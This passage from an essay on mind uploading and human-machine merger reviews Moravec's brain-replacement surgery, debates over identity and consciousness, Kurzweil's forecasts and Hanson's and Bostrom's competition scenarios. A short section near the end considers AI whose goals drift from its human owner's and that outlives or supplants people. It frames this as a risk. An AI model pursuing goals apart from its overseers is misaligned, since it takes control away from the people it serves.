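4. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes override the nearby neurons, so the rest of the brain receives the program's signals instead of the tissue's. The patient switches back and forth and should feel no difference.
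5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the layer and moves down a fraction of a millimetre.

When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand. The body goes into spasms and dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes in a new robot body. The computer has a speed control, so the patient can think a thousand times faster. It can also store backup copies of the patient's mind in case of accidents.

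In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec has a surgeon replace a patient's neurons in clumps of about 100. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so if the patient spent one minute testing each clump, the operation would take over 1,600 years. Working in layers would reduce the operation to a few hundred rounds.

Moravec also suggested several less alarming methods:

| Method | What the machine copies | What happens to the brain |
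|---|---|---|
| Surgery, layer by layer | The structure and signals of living tissue | The surgeon removes it during the operation |
| Implants | The work of each part as it fails | Artificial parts slowly take its place |
| A computer linking the two hemispheres | The traffic between them | It dies of natural causes while the computer takes over |
| A single scan | The whole brain at once | It can survive alongside the copy |
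| A wearable mimic | Speech and behaviour over many years | It dies of natural causes and the mimic carries on |

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of a merger between humans and machines rely on implants, which would replace failing tissue over many years. There would never be a second being who might be the patient. With a scan, the original person and the copy could both exist from the start, and either might be the patient.

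The mimic is the least convincing method because it copies what a person does, not how the brain does it. Moravec thought it would soon fool the wearer's friends on the phone. In 2024, Stanford researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched participants' answers about 85 percent as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If two hours of conversation is enough for that, a good imitation is weak evidence that a person's mind has moved into the machine.

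### Pattern identity

Moravec defends the transfer with a view he calls pattern identity. He contrasts it with body identity, the view that a person is the stuff of a particular body and survives only as long as that stuff continues. His argument can be set out like this:

1. A person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, not the machinery that supports them.
2. Different machinery can support the same pattern and process.
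3. A mind transfer reproduces them in a computer.
4. Therefore the person survives the transfer, even if the body does not.

Moravec illustrates this with the sentence "I am not jelly", which travels from his brain through a keyboard and wiring into thousands of printed books and remains one message. It disappears only when the last copy is gone and nobody remembers it.

The example supports the second premise but not the first, on which the argument mainly depends. A message or novel can exist in many copies, whereas a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* is not the original painting. Someone who believes in body identity thinks people are like paintings, so a fact about sentences gives them no reason to change their mind.

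Gradual replacement is a better argument against body identity, the view that a person is the material their body is made of. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, when Moravec was in high school, another student claimed that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec proposed replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial equivalents and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. Living bodies constantly exchange old material for new, so anyone who accepts that a person survives this exchange has to explain why an artificial part would be different.

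A person might survive a lifetime of implants because each new part joins a body that goes on existing the whole time. This reasoning wouldn't apply to somebody who was scanned and rebuilt elsewhere. Moravec's surgery is harder to classify, because the brain shrinks to nothing while a program grows in a separate box.

### When two patients wake up

Suppose a machine scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends the description to two receivers, each of which builds a copy. Both copies wake up remembering the traveller's life. Moravec insists that both are the traveller. In his view they become separate people only as their experiences diverge. He therefore holds that destroying one copy immediately kills nobody, but destroying it a year later is the murder of "a unique human being". He admits that it is as hard to say when this change happens as to say when a fetus becomes a person.

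The traveller can't be the same person as both copies, because the copies would then have to be the same person as each other, and after a year they plainly are not. Choosing one of them would be arbitrary. It also seems odd to say that the traveller is neither, because on Moravec's view the traveller would have survived if either copy had been made alone, and making the other as well can hardly cause the traveller's death.

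In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the traveller is neither copy, but that this doesn't matter. What people have reason to care about is that somebody in the future will have memories, intentions and a character that continue from their own. Two people can each continue one person in this way, even though one person cannot be identical to two. Parfit therefore thought that being duplicated was about as good as ordinary survival.

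Moravec himself raises the obvious objection that the copy may have a wonderful time exploring the universe, but that is "no comfort to my mortal remains". The objection is strongest when the original survives the scan. Parfit imagined a traveller who learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days, while his replica on Mars is healthy. He held that even in this case, dying while the replica lives on is nearly as good as surviving, though most people in that position would probably be terrified.

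Moravec calls such fear an "evolutionary hangover" from the time when everybody had only one copy. But a fear can come from evolution and still be justified, as the fear of heights often is. Moravec can dismiss the fear only if pattern identity is true, and the fear is one of the main reasons to doubt that it is.

Parfit's view also makes survival a matter of degree, since memories and character can continue more or less fully. Moravec expected uploaded people to exchange memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's lives. In 1986 he concluded that in the very long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on alone or together with "direct transcriptions of ourselves". If so, uploading only delays succession, though the delay could last thousands of years and matter a great deal to the people living through it.

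### Whether the copy would be conscious

Parfit's view offers little comfort if the copy feels nothing. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back answers so good that they think someone inside understands Chinese. Rationally Speaking (2013) explains that Searle was targeting the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules (syntax) and that their meaning (semantics) somehow emerges. He argued that a simulated brain does not think, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet, and concluded that no program can produce understanding by itself.

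The philosopher Colin McGinn brought up the Chinese Room in his January 1999 *New York Times* review of Moravec's book *Robot*. *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999* (Moravec, 1999) quotes him as calling it a "devastating" argument against machine understanding. Moravec replied that a person would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to work out each second of intelligent conversation by hand. (At one instruction a second, his own estimate of the brain's computing power implies over three million years.) He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, so the person's lack of understanding proves nothing.

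This is a fair warning against trusting intuitions about a clerk with a rule book, but Searle had already answered this type of reply. He argued that if the clerk memorised all the rules and did the work in his head, without any paper, he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of machine understanding can say that the clerk's head would then contain two minds, only one of which speaks Chinese. Neither side has found a test that the other would accept.

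*Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999) also offers an explanation of inner experience. People attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that behaves enough like a person. A machine that can do the same can also attribute beliefs and feelings to itself, and Moravec thinks this gives it an inner life. His theory explains why a machine would claim to be conscious, but not why the claim would be true. Chatbots can already describe feelings of their own, but they might do so only because they learned from human writing.

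### What the button can't test

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose had reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He found the operation "horrific" and suggested that patients might lose their awareness without noticing. Losing a small part of the cortex can be hard to detect, and as more of the brain went, less of the patient would be left to detect anything. He also complained that Moravec never told readers how controversial his assumptions were. Penrose described three views of the mind, and each gives the patient a different fate:

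| View | Can a computer reproduce what the brain does? | Would the computer be conscious? | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's, known as strong AI | Yes | Yes | Wakes up in the machine, if pattern identity is true |
| Searle's | Yes | No | Disappears, while the robot claims to feel fine |
| Penrose's own | No | No | The surgeon never gets the program to match the tissue |

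Penrose thought that consciousness depends on physical processes no computer can simulate. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they can't merely be following rules. Most logicians reject this because mathematicians would have to know that the rules were consistent, and they have no infallible way to tell. The operation would still test his view, because if he is right, the discrepancies on the surgeon's screen would never go away.

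The button would not test Searle's objection. If the program sends exactly the signals the tissue would have sent, the patient will report feeling no different whether or not anything has been lost. The button can show that the surgeon worked accurately, but not that the patient is still conscious.

In a 1992 book, Searle described one way a patient might experience the gradual replacement of his brain with silicon chips. The patient realises that he is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice saying that he sees perfectly well. This is hard to believe, because realising something is also a function of the brain, and the scenario assumes that the brain functions exactly as before.

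### Fading and dancing qualia

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) uses the same kind of replacement to argue that the patient would remain conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Chalmers defends a principle he calls organizational invariance, which holds that two systems have identical experiences if their functional organisation matches in fine enough detail, whatever their parts are made of. Two systems have the same functional organisation if their parts correspond and affect one another in the same way.

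Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a brain has no experiences. Chalmers imagines replacing the brain's neurons with silicon chips one at a time while its owner watches a basketball game. Each chip responds to inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then either vanish at a single step or fade along the way.

If conscious experience vanished suddenly as chips replaced a brain's neurons one by one, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers says that no known law of nature contains a jump like that. If experience faded gradually, there would be someone halfway along, whom he calls Joe, who sees pale pink where he used to see bright red. Joe would still insist that he saw bright red. Though rational and attentive, he would be wrong about nearly everything he felt and could never discover his mistake.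 Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the chips would preserve experience.

Chalmers's dancing qualia argument gives the patient a switch much like Moravec's button. Suppose that a silicon circuit would produce blue experiences where the brain tissue produces red ones. A surgeon installs the circuit beside the tissue, and the switch selects between them. As the patient flips it, his experience alternates between red and blue, but he notices no change. Chalmers originally considered this even less believable than Joe's situation.

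Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that a patient could fail to notice a change in conscious experience when a circuit replaces brain tissue. If the circuit sends the front of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, introspection receives no new information, so it would naturally miss the change. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the patient's failure to notice as evidence that the experience stayed the same.

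Chalmers says nothing is wrong with Joe because he functions just as he did before. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection has plainly gone wrong, and that Chalmers begs the question by measuring health by function alone. Mogensen (2025) reports this exchange in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* and notes that Chalmers has since come to regard fading qualia as the stronger of his two arguments.

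Mogensen adds his own reply, which assumes that consciousness is a pattern of activity across a whole brain and that only living tissue can count as a brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the object in the skull is still a brain, just as it becomes unclear whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap. It would then be equally unclear whether Joe is conscious. No single replacement would end his experience, and he could never be wrong about having a faded experience, because he would have either the full experience or none.

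The reply avoids both of Chalmers's options, but it implies that halfway through Moravec's operation there would be no fact about whether a conscious subject was on the table or whether a cut hurt. It also assumes that consciousness needs living tissue, which is what the two sides disagree about. Mogensen aims only to show that someone who already believes this can keep believing it.

Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his principle, and it doesn't guarantee that silicon can do everything neurons do. Moravec claims more than the principle supports. His surgeon sometimes merges the programs for several clumps into a more efficient one, and he thinks later rewrites could change a mind's program beyond recognition without harming the person. But a rewritten program might produce the same behaviour by different steps. It would then lack the original organisation, and Chalmers's argument wouldn't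 apply to it. By that argument, a slow, literal copy would be safer.

### A mind without a body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opens her 1999 book *How We Became Posthuman* with Moravec's operation, which struck her as a nightmare. She objects that it treats the mind as information that happens to be in a body. She traces this view to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon defined information without regard to its meaning or the material carrying it. His definition was useful for designing telephone systems, but Hayles argues that later writers mistook a simplification for a truth about minds. She doubts that a mind shaped by a human body would stay the same in a different one.

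The operation partly supports her view, because the surgeon copies the brain but throws away the glands, the gut and the spinal cord. Hormones from the body affect mood, appetite and sleep, so the computer would also have to imitate their effects, or the patient would wake up a different person.

Moravec had conceded part of this in 1992. He observed that people floating in a dark tank of warm salt water begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours without sensation. He concluded that an uploaded human might live without a physical body, but "never without the illusion of having one". His storage estimate for the solar system therefore included simulated bodies.

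Moravec expected many people to eventually give up these simulated bodies, which would be a burden among faster programs, and then start replacing their inner mental processes. He wrote that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". He and Hayles therefore agree that a human mind can't shed its body and stay human, but they disagree about whether that would be a loss.

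### Brain maps and simulations in 2026

The largest complete wiring diagrams so far are of fruit flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a diagram of a female's whole brain, and a 2025 preprint described a male's brain and nerve cord, which together have about 166,000 neurons. Maps of mammal brains cover only small samples of tissue.

| What researchers mapped | Year | Cells | Synapses (connections) | Share of the brain |
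|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 neurons | About 7,000 | Whole nervous system |
| Female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | About 50 million | Whole brain |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | 57,000 | 150 million | About a millionth |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | 200,000 | 523 million | About a five-hundredth |

Software traced most of the cells in the mouse and human samples, and people have checked only a small fraction of the tracings. The images of the human sample fill 1.4 petabytes, so images of a whole brain at that resolution would fill about two billion terabytes. Moravec's figure for storing a mind, 10¹⁵ bits, is only 125 terabytes. Much of the image data would be unnecessary after the connections were traced, but the scanner would still have to collect it.

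Simulations reproduce much less than the maps contain. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, researchers turned the fly's wiring diagram into a model of its entire brain, using the same simple equations for every neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. This is impressive for such a crude model, but it covers only a few reflexes.

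Size is no longer the main obstacle. Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a simulation with 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has. They had to estimate its connections from scans that show bundles of fibres rather than individual synapses, so the simulation does not reproduce any specific person's brain.

Forty years after the roundworm's wiring diagram was published, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. In 2023 Princeton researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and found that the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that act at a distance. Wiring diagrams also don't directly show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience, and a copy without the rules for those changes could not form new memories.

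The closest thing to Moravec's button is a memory implant that American researchers tested in people with epilepsy in 2018. A program recorded signals in one part of the hippocampus, calculated how the next part should respond, and stimulated that part with the calculated pattern. The patients' recall improved by about 35 percent. The implant assisted living tissue but did not replace any. Neuralink's implant, which lets paralysed people control computers, has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

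Researchers make the detailed maps by slicing dead tissue thinly enough for an electron microscope. In 2018 a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig's brain well enough to trace its connections, using chemicals that would kill a living patient. So if anyone ever copies a human brain, the first successful method will probably be to scan someone already dead. That patient could not compare the program with the tissue first and would have to rely entirely on pattern identity.

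## Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built early text-reading and speech-recognition systems and now works at Google, expects people to become machines gradually. Tiny devices would enter the living brain and connect it to computers, and over the years the added parts would take over most of the person's thinking. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) places this merger near the end of a history that begins with the first atoms.

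### Six epochs

| Epoch | What carries the information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of activity in nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

In Kurzweil's account, each epoch uses the previous epoch's methods to create the next, so DNA produced brains and brains produced technology. In the sixth epoch, which resembles Moravec's cyberspace, intelligence reorganises nearby matter to compute as well as physics allows, then spreads outwards at the speed of light. It might spread faster than light if physics permits, though Kurzweil admits this is highly speculative.

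The earlier epochs give less support to a merger in the fifth than they seem to. Brains still need DNA, and DNA still consists of atoms, so each new stage has depended on the earlier ones. But a computer doesn't need a brain inside it to keep running. The sequence would look just as regular if machines replaced people in the fifth epoch instead of merging with them.

### How the machine part outgrows the brain

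Kurzweil expects billions of nanobots, robots measured in thousandths of a millimetre, to travel through the brain's capillaries. They would exchange signals with neurons, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add to the brain's intelligence. Biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, but the machine intelligence would at least double in power every year. If it started with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, it would match the brain after ten years and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty.

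Kurzweil expects computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and dates the Singularity to 2045. He means that change will become too fast for unenhanced people to follow, not that it will grow without limit, as the function 1/x does near its mathematical singularity at x = 0. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he agrees that the Singularity will not be a discrete event.

The 2045 date comes from a calculation about computers. Kurzweil scaled up estimates for small parts of the brain, including Moravec's for the retina, and got 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole. To be cautious he used 10¹⁶, and he allowed 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind. He then projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and that people would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing:

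- New computers each year: 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second
- All human brains: 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations a second

The computers sold in one year would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. The calculation does not cover nanobots or how to connect a computer to a neuron.

The hardware is also behind schedule. A thousand dollars bought about 10⁹ calculations a second in 2005, and Kurzweil projected 10¹⁶ by 2025. In late 2026 it buys roughly 10¹⁴, and only at low precision. Computing per dollar has doubled about every 15 months, but it would have to double every six months to reach 10²⁶ calculations a second per thousand dollars by 2045. At the 15-month pace, the computers sold in 2045 would have about 30 times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil's threshold would arrive more than 30 years late.

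In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his main dates, predicting that AI will surpass people by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and that people will be able to connect their brains directly to it by 2045. He now predicts that merging with AI will multiply human intelligence a millionfold, a smaller gain than he had claimed before. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which criticises his forecasts, quotes his earlier claim of a billionfold increase by 2045.

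### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from a general law, which Kurzweil set out in *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It holds that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of growth itself rises, because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money for improving it. He also holds that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to count each decade at its final rate:

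10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Smooth growth would give about 14,800 years of progress. A larger problem is that progress has no unit. Kurzweil's law extends from quantities researchers can measure, such as computing per dollar or the cost of sequencing DNA, to years of progress, which nobody has measured.

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, and on logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. But a list will produce such a line whenever its author includes more detail about recent times. In any list where each event is half as old as the one before, the gap after each event is half its age, so the points fall on a straight line.

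Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists show the same trend, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This shows that he didn't choose events to fit the trend, but modern people compiled all the lists, and they know far more about recent inventions than ancient ones. The physicist Theodore Modis, who combined the lists into 28 milestones, thought the same data fitted the first half of an S-curve, which would soon begin to flatten.

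*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that Kurzweil cherry-picks technologies that follow his law. Processor clock speed, one of his own examples, has since stopped following it. Clock speeds rose exponentially until about 2005, when heat became a problem, and the fastest desktop chips have not even doubled in clock speed since.

Kurzweil expects progress in each technology to level off and a new method to take over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Chip makers got around the problem of heat by putting more processors on each chip, which kept computing per dollar growing. But the three-dimensional molecular circuits he expected next have not replaced silicon, and the growth has been slower than he forecast.

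Kurzweil also relies on machines improving their own design. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, shows how this could level off too. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one about 40 percent more intelligent than itself (√2 ≈ 1.41). The next gain would be about 19 percent, and all the gains after the first AI would together only double its intelligence. Naam's result depends on the assumed square relationship, which nobody has measured, and it leaves out the extra work that many copies of the AI could do.

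### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three ways they considered of getting that software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one without fully understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

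In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book. His main answer to doubts about the brain's complexity is that the brain's design is much simpler than the finished brain. The human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, which he calculates is about a billion times less information than the finished brain contains.

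But a genome builds a brain only with the help of a living cell, a body and years of experience. A short description can also be very hard to understand. Biologists published the roundworm's genome in 1998, and they still can't fully simulate the worm.

Brain scanning provides a better test of the law. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that its resolution was doubling every year. At that rate, scans would be about a million times finer by 2025. In 2024 French researchers released images from the most powerful MRI scanner for people. The images showed details a fifth of a millimetre across, about five times finer than an ordinary scan but still about ten times the width of a neuron's cell body.

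Allen and Greaves were right about the brain but too pessimistic about building AI from scratch. Engineers produced programs that converse and reason by training large neural networks on human writing, without first learning how the brain does these things. AI Impacts had warned that Allen and Greaves's argument lacked the measurements needed to say where progress would be by a given date. The success of these programs supports Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 much more than the one for 2045, because a merger needs devices that can work with living neurons.

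### Predictions that can be judged

| Prediction in the 2005 book | Due | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers with the brain's computing power | About 2010 | Right, on his estimate of 10¹⁶; one reached it in 2011 |
| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight | About 2015 | Wrong; the best drugs came later and reduce appetite |
| The brain's computing power for $1,000 | About 2020 | Wrong, by a factor of roughly 100 |
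| A detailed understanding of every brain region | About 2025 | Wrong |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Partly right; AI matches many abilities without modelling the brain |
| Machines that make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | Nothing close |
| Computers that pass the Turing test | 2029 | Close; AI already passes short versions |

In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program and had to say which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet, running until 2029, on a harder version of the test in which interviews last hours.

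Kurzweil's forecasts did best where they depended on computers alone and worst where they also needed progress in biology or in building things from molecules. He has been too optimistic about those two fields, and the merger depends on both. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong graded about a hundred forecasts that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019 and found more than half of them false.

### Brain implants in 2026

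| Implant | Recipients | Electrodes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implants | Over a million devices by 2022 | 12–24 | Send sound to the auditory nerve |
| Deep brain stimulators | Over 200,000 people | Usually 4–16 | Reduce tremor and stiffness |
| Neuralink | 21 people by January 2026 | 1,024 | Lets paralysed people move a cursor or robot arm |
| Synchron | 10 people | 16 | Lets paralysed people select items on a screen |

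Synchron's device is the closest to Kurzweil's plan in that surgeons insert it through a blood vessel. But it is several centimetres long and stays in a large vein, while his nanobots would have to fit through capillaries narrower than a hair.

The common implants send simple signals into the nervous system, and the newer ones mostly read out a person's intended movements. Neither kind adds to general intelligence. Neuralink's fastest users control a cursor at eight to ten bits a second, about as well as someone using a mouse.

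More electrodes may not raise that figure much. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people type, play games and solve puzzles at only about ten bits a second, although their senses take in around a billion. If the brain makes decisions that slowly, most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused, and Kurzweil's devices would have to do some of the thinking themselves.

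They would also need vastly more contact with the brain. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Going from a thousand neurons to a billion takes 20 doublings, or nearly 150 years at that pace. If the number doubled every year, as Kurzweil's law would suggest, the increase would take 20 years and finish close to his date.

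### Altman's merge

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, took up the idea in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had already started, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. In his view, people could either find a successful way to merge or become the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. In a 2025 essay that TechRadar quotes, he still expected a merge but wrote that it "happens slowly".

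On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his 2017 essay. The two are compatible, since he had proposed merging as the alternative to replacement, and a tool that becomes part of a person still augments them. In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), that compares AI to electricity reaching a rural town. Altman also remains interested in brain links. In January OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded that hopes to communicate with neurons using ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes.

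Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even a successful merger with machines would mean the extinction of the human species. This could be true in a biological sense without anyone dying, if everybody merged and nobody had unenhanced children. Kurzweil replies to such worries that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". But he defines humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, so machines that had replaced every person could also count as human, as long as they kept expanding.

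Kurzweil thinks people could refuse to merge with machines, because the machines would revere their biological ancestors and could satisfy them with a trivial portion of their intelligence. All life on Earth is such a tiny share of the solar system's matter that preserving it would take almost no resources. He compares this to people preserving the rain forest, and a sceptical character in his book points out how badly that is going. Even if protecting humans took few resources, the machines would still have to want to do it.

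### Whether the human part would still steer

Kurzweil expects that by 2100 the machine part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the biological part. The biological brain would then do about one part in 10²⁴ of a merged person's thinking.

A small part of a system can steer the rest. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams in a brain of about 1,400 grams, and it makes a person hungry while the rest of the brain works out how to get food. But the rest of the brain can't easily rewrite the hypothalamus, and the two die together. By contrast, computers outside the skull could change their own programs and outlive the brain, and they might belong to a company.

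The faster the machine part ran, the harder it would be for the brain to steer it. If it ran a million times faster than neurons, it would experience eleven and a half days for every second the brain spent on a decision. The brain could do little more than approve or reject the machine part's summaries. Altman's signs that the merge has begun also suggest that the human part would have little control, since in his examples people follow instructions from their phones.

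The person might not mind if the machine part had the same goals, so some people propose merging as protection against AI that turns on humanity. But somebody would first have to solve the problem merging was supposed to avoid, by building a machine part that reliably shared its owner's goals and kept them while it improved itself. If the builders failed, the result could be a successor with a human brain attached, which would continue almost unchanged after the brain died.

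Merging would also come late. In Kurzweil's schedule, AI reaches human level in 2029 and the Singularity follows in 2045. The most capable minds could have no human part for much of those 16 years, and the slow progress of brain implants suggests the wait would be longer. People would have to control those machines by other means until they could merge with them.

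## Competition that removes human traits

Even if people survive the move into a computer, they will have to pay for memory and computing time in competition with programs that never had a body. In 1992 Moravec argued that this competition would remove one human trait after another until nothing human was left.

### The price of a simulated body

Moravec compared an uploaded mind in its simulated body to a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. Other programs might appear to the upload as animals or demons, data as treasure chests, and accounts as gold coins. The upload would need computing power both for the programs that turn data into scenery and for the human parts of its mind, which would have to turn the scenery back into ideas.

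The upload could cut its costs in stages:

1. It drops the simulated body and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses. Simpler programs give it roughly the same experience, but with only the details it would notice.
2. It replaces some of its inner thinking with programs bought from AIs.
3. It goes on replacing parts until its thinking shows no trace of ever having had a body.

By Moravec's storage estimates, a person with a body and surroundings takes up about a thousand times as much memory as the mind alone, so the rent for one complete human could house about a thousand bodiless minds. This creates a strong incentive to drop the body, though the person would notice little change. Replacing the inner thinking, by contrast, removes the person, and Moravec doesn't estimate how much that would save.

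He expected a few uploads to hold out by selling art with a human flavour. Others could too if they owned their memory or earned far more than they spent. His argument is strongest if wages fall to about the cost of running a mind.

### Wages that fall to the cost of running a copy

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* explains why wages might fall that far. An "em" is an emulation, a scanned human brain running on a computer. Suppose programmers earn $30 an hour, running a copied programmer costs $2 an hour, and the wage halves whenever the number of programmers quadruples.

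| Programmers, compared with the start | Hourly wage | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $28.00 |
| 4 | $15.00 | $13.00 |
| 16 | $7.50 | $5.50 |
| 64 | $3.75 | $1.75 |
| 225 | $2.00 | Nothing |

As long as a copy of a programmer earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another. The copies can all come from one good programmer who is willing to be copied. Copying stops after fewer than eight doublings, when there are 225 times as many programmers. Together they earn 15 times as much as all programmers did before, but each earns only a fifteenth of what a programmer used to earn.

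Now suppose one copy gives up its simulated body and costs $1.80 an hour to run. The saving hardly matters when the wage is $30 an hour, but when it is $2, copies of the cheaper mind can push the wage down to $1.80, and everyone who kept a body loses 20 cents an hour until they run out of money.

Growing demand for programmers might not hold wages up. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, estimates that a population of uploads could double in days or less, faster than any economy. He adds that a government that guaranteed every upload an income would soon go bankrupt unless it also limited copying.

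Hanson's ems are still recognisably human. They remember human lives, make friends and fall in love, mostly in virtual reality. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a biological brain, and many are short-lived copies made for one task. Biological humans retire on their investments, which leaves people who have none without support. If investments doubled every month along with the economy, a thousand dollars would become about four million in a year.

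The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim", a criticism Hanson disputed. Monthly doubling is about ten times faster than Binder's central estimate for an automated economy. Caplan also argued that employers would copy the most docile, robot-like people. Hanson rejected this too, but any employer choosing whom to copy would favour some kinds of people over others. So even if nobody edited a mind, the em population could be human and still lack much of the variety found among people.

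Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. That gap is plausible at first, but it may not last. His era might take only one or two calendar years, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Ems could spend much of that time on research, and a cheaper mind would be one of the most profitable things to invent.

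### Two ways to lose what people value

Bostrom describes what could happen once engineers can separate a mind into working parts and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload could rent its arithmetic from one company and its language from another, then hire an "executive" module to read its goals and manage its life. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking would lose business to those that don't. The result might be a society of immense wealth and skill in which nobody is conscious.

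Bostrom does not object to minds made of silicon, but he does object to a world without conscious minds. He admits that outsourcing may not go this far. The parts of a mind might work well only when they are fitted to one another, so the cheapest arrangement could still resemble a whole person. Chalmers's argument that silicon copies would be conscious would not cover a mind that had outsourced its parts.

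In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Love, jokes and music were useful to our ancestors, or at least did them no great harm, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. Such activities might survive as ways to show off ability, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Bostrom doubts this because uploads reproduce by copying, so they have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly instead of relying on displays. A display that takes great effort or resources can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own property.

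Minds that value such things might remain as numerous while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives. People who care mainly about those already alive might find it acceptable.

### Why Bostrom wants a single authority

Bostrom's remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals. If it started out equal to a rival and its economy grew by 90 percent a year while the rival's doubled, the rival's economy would be ten times larger after 45 years. If those were monthly growth rates, it would take less than four years.

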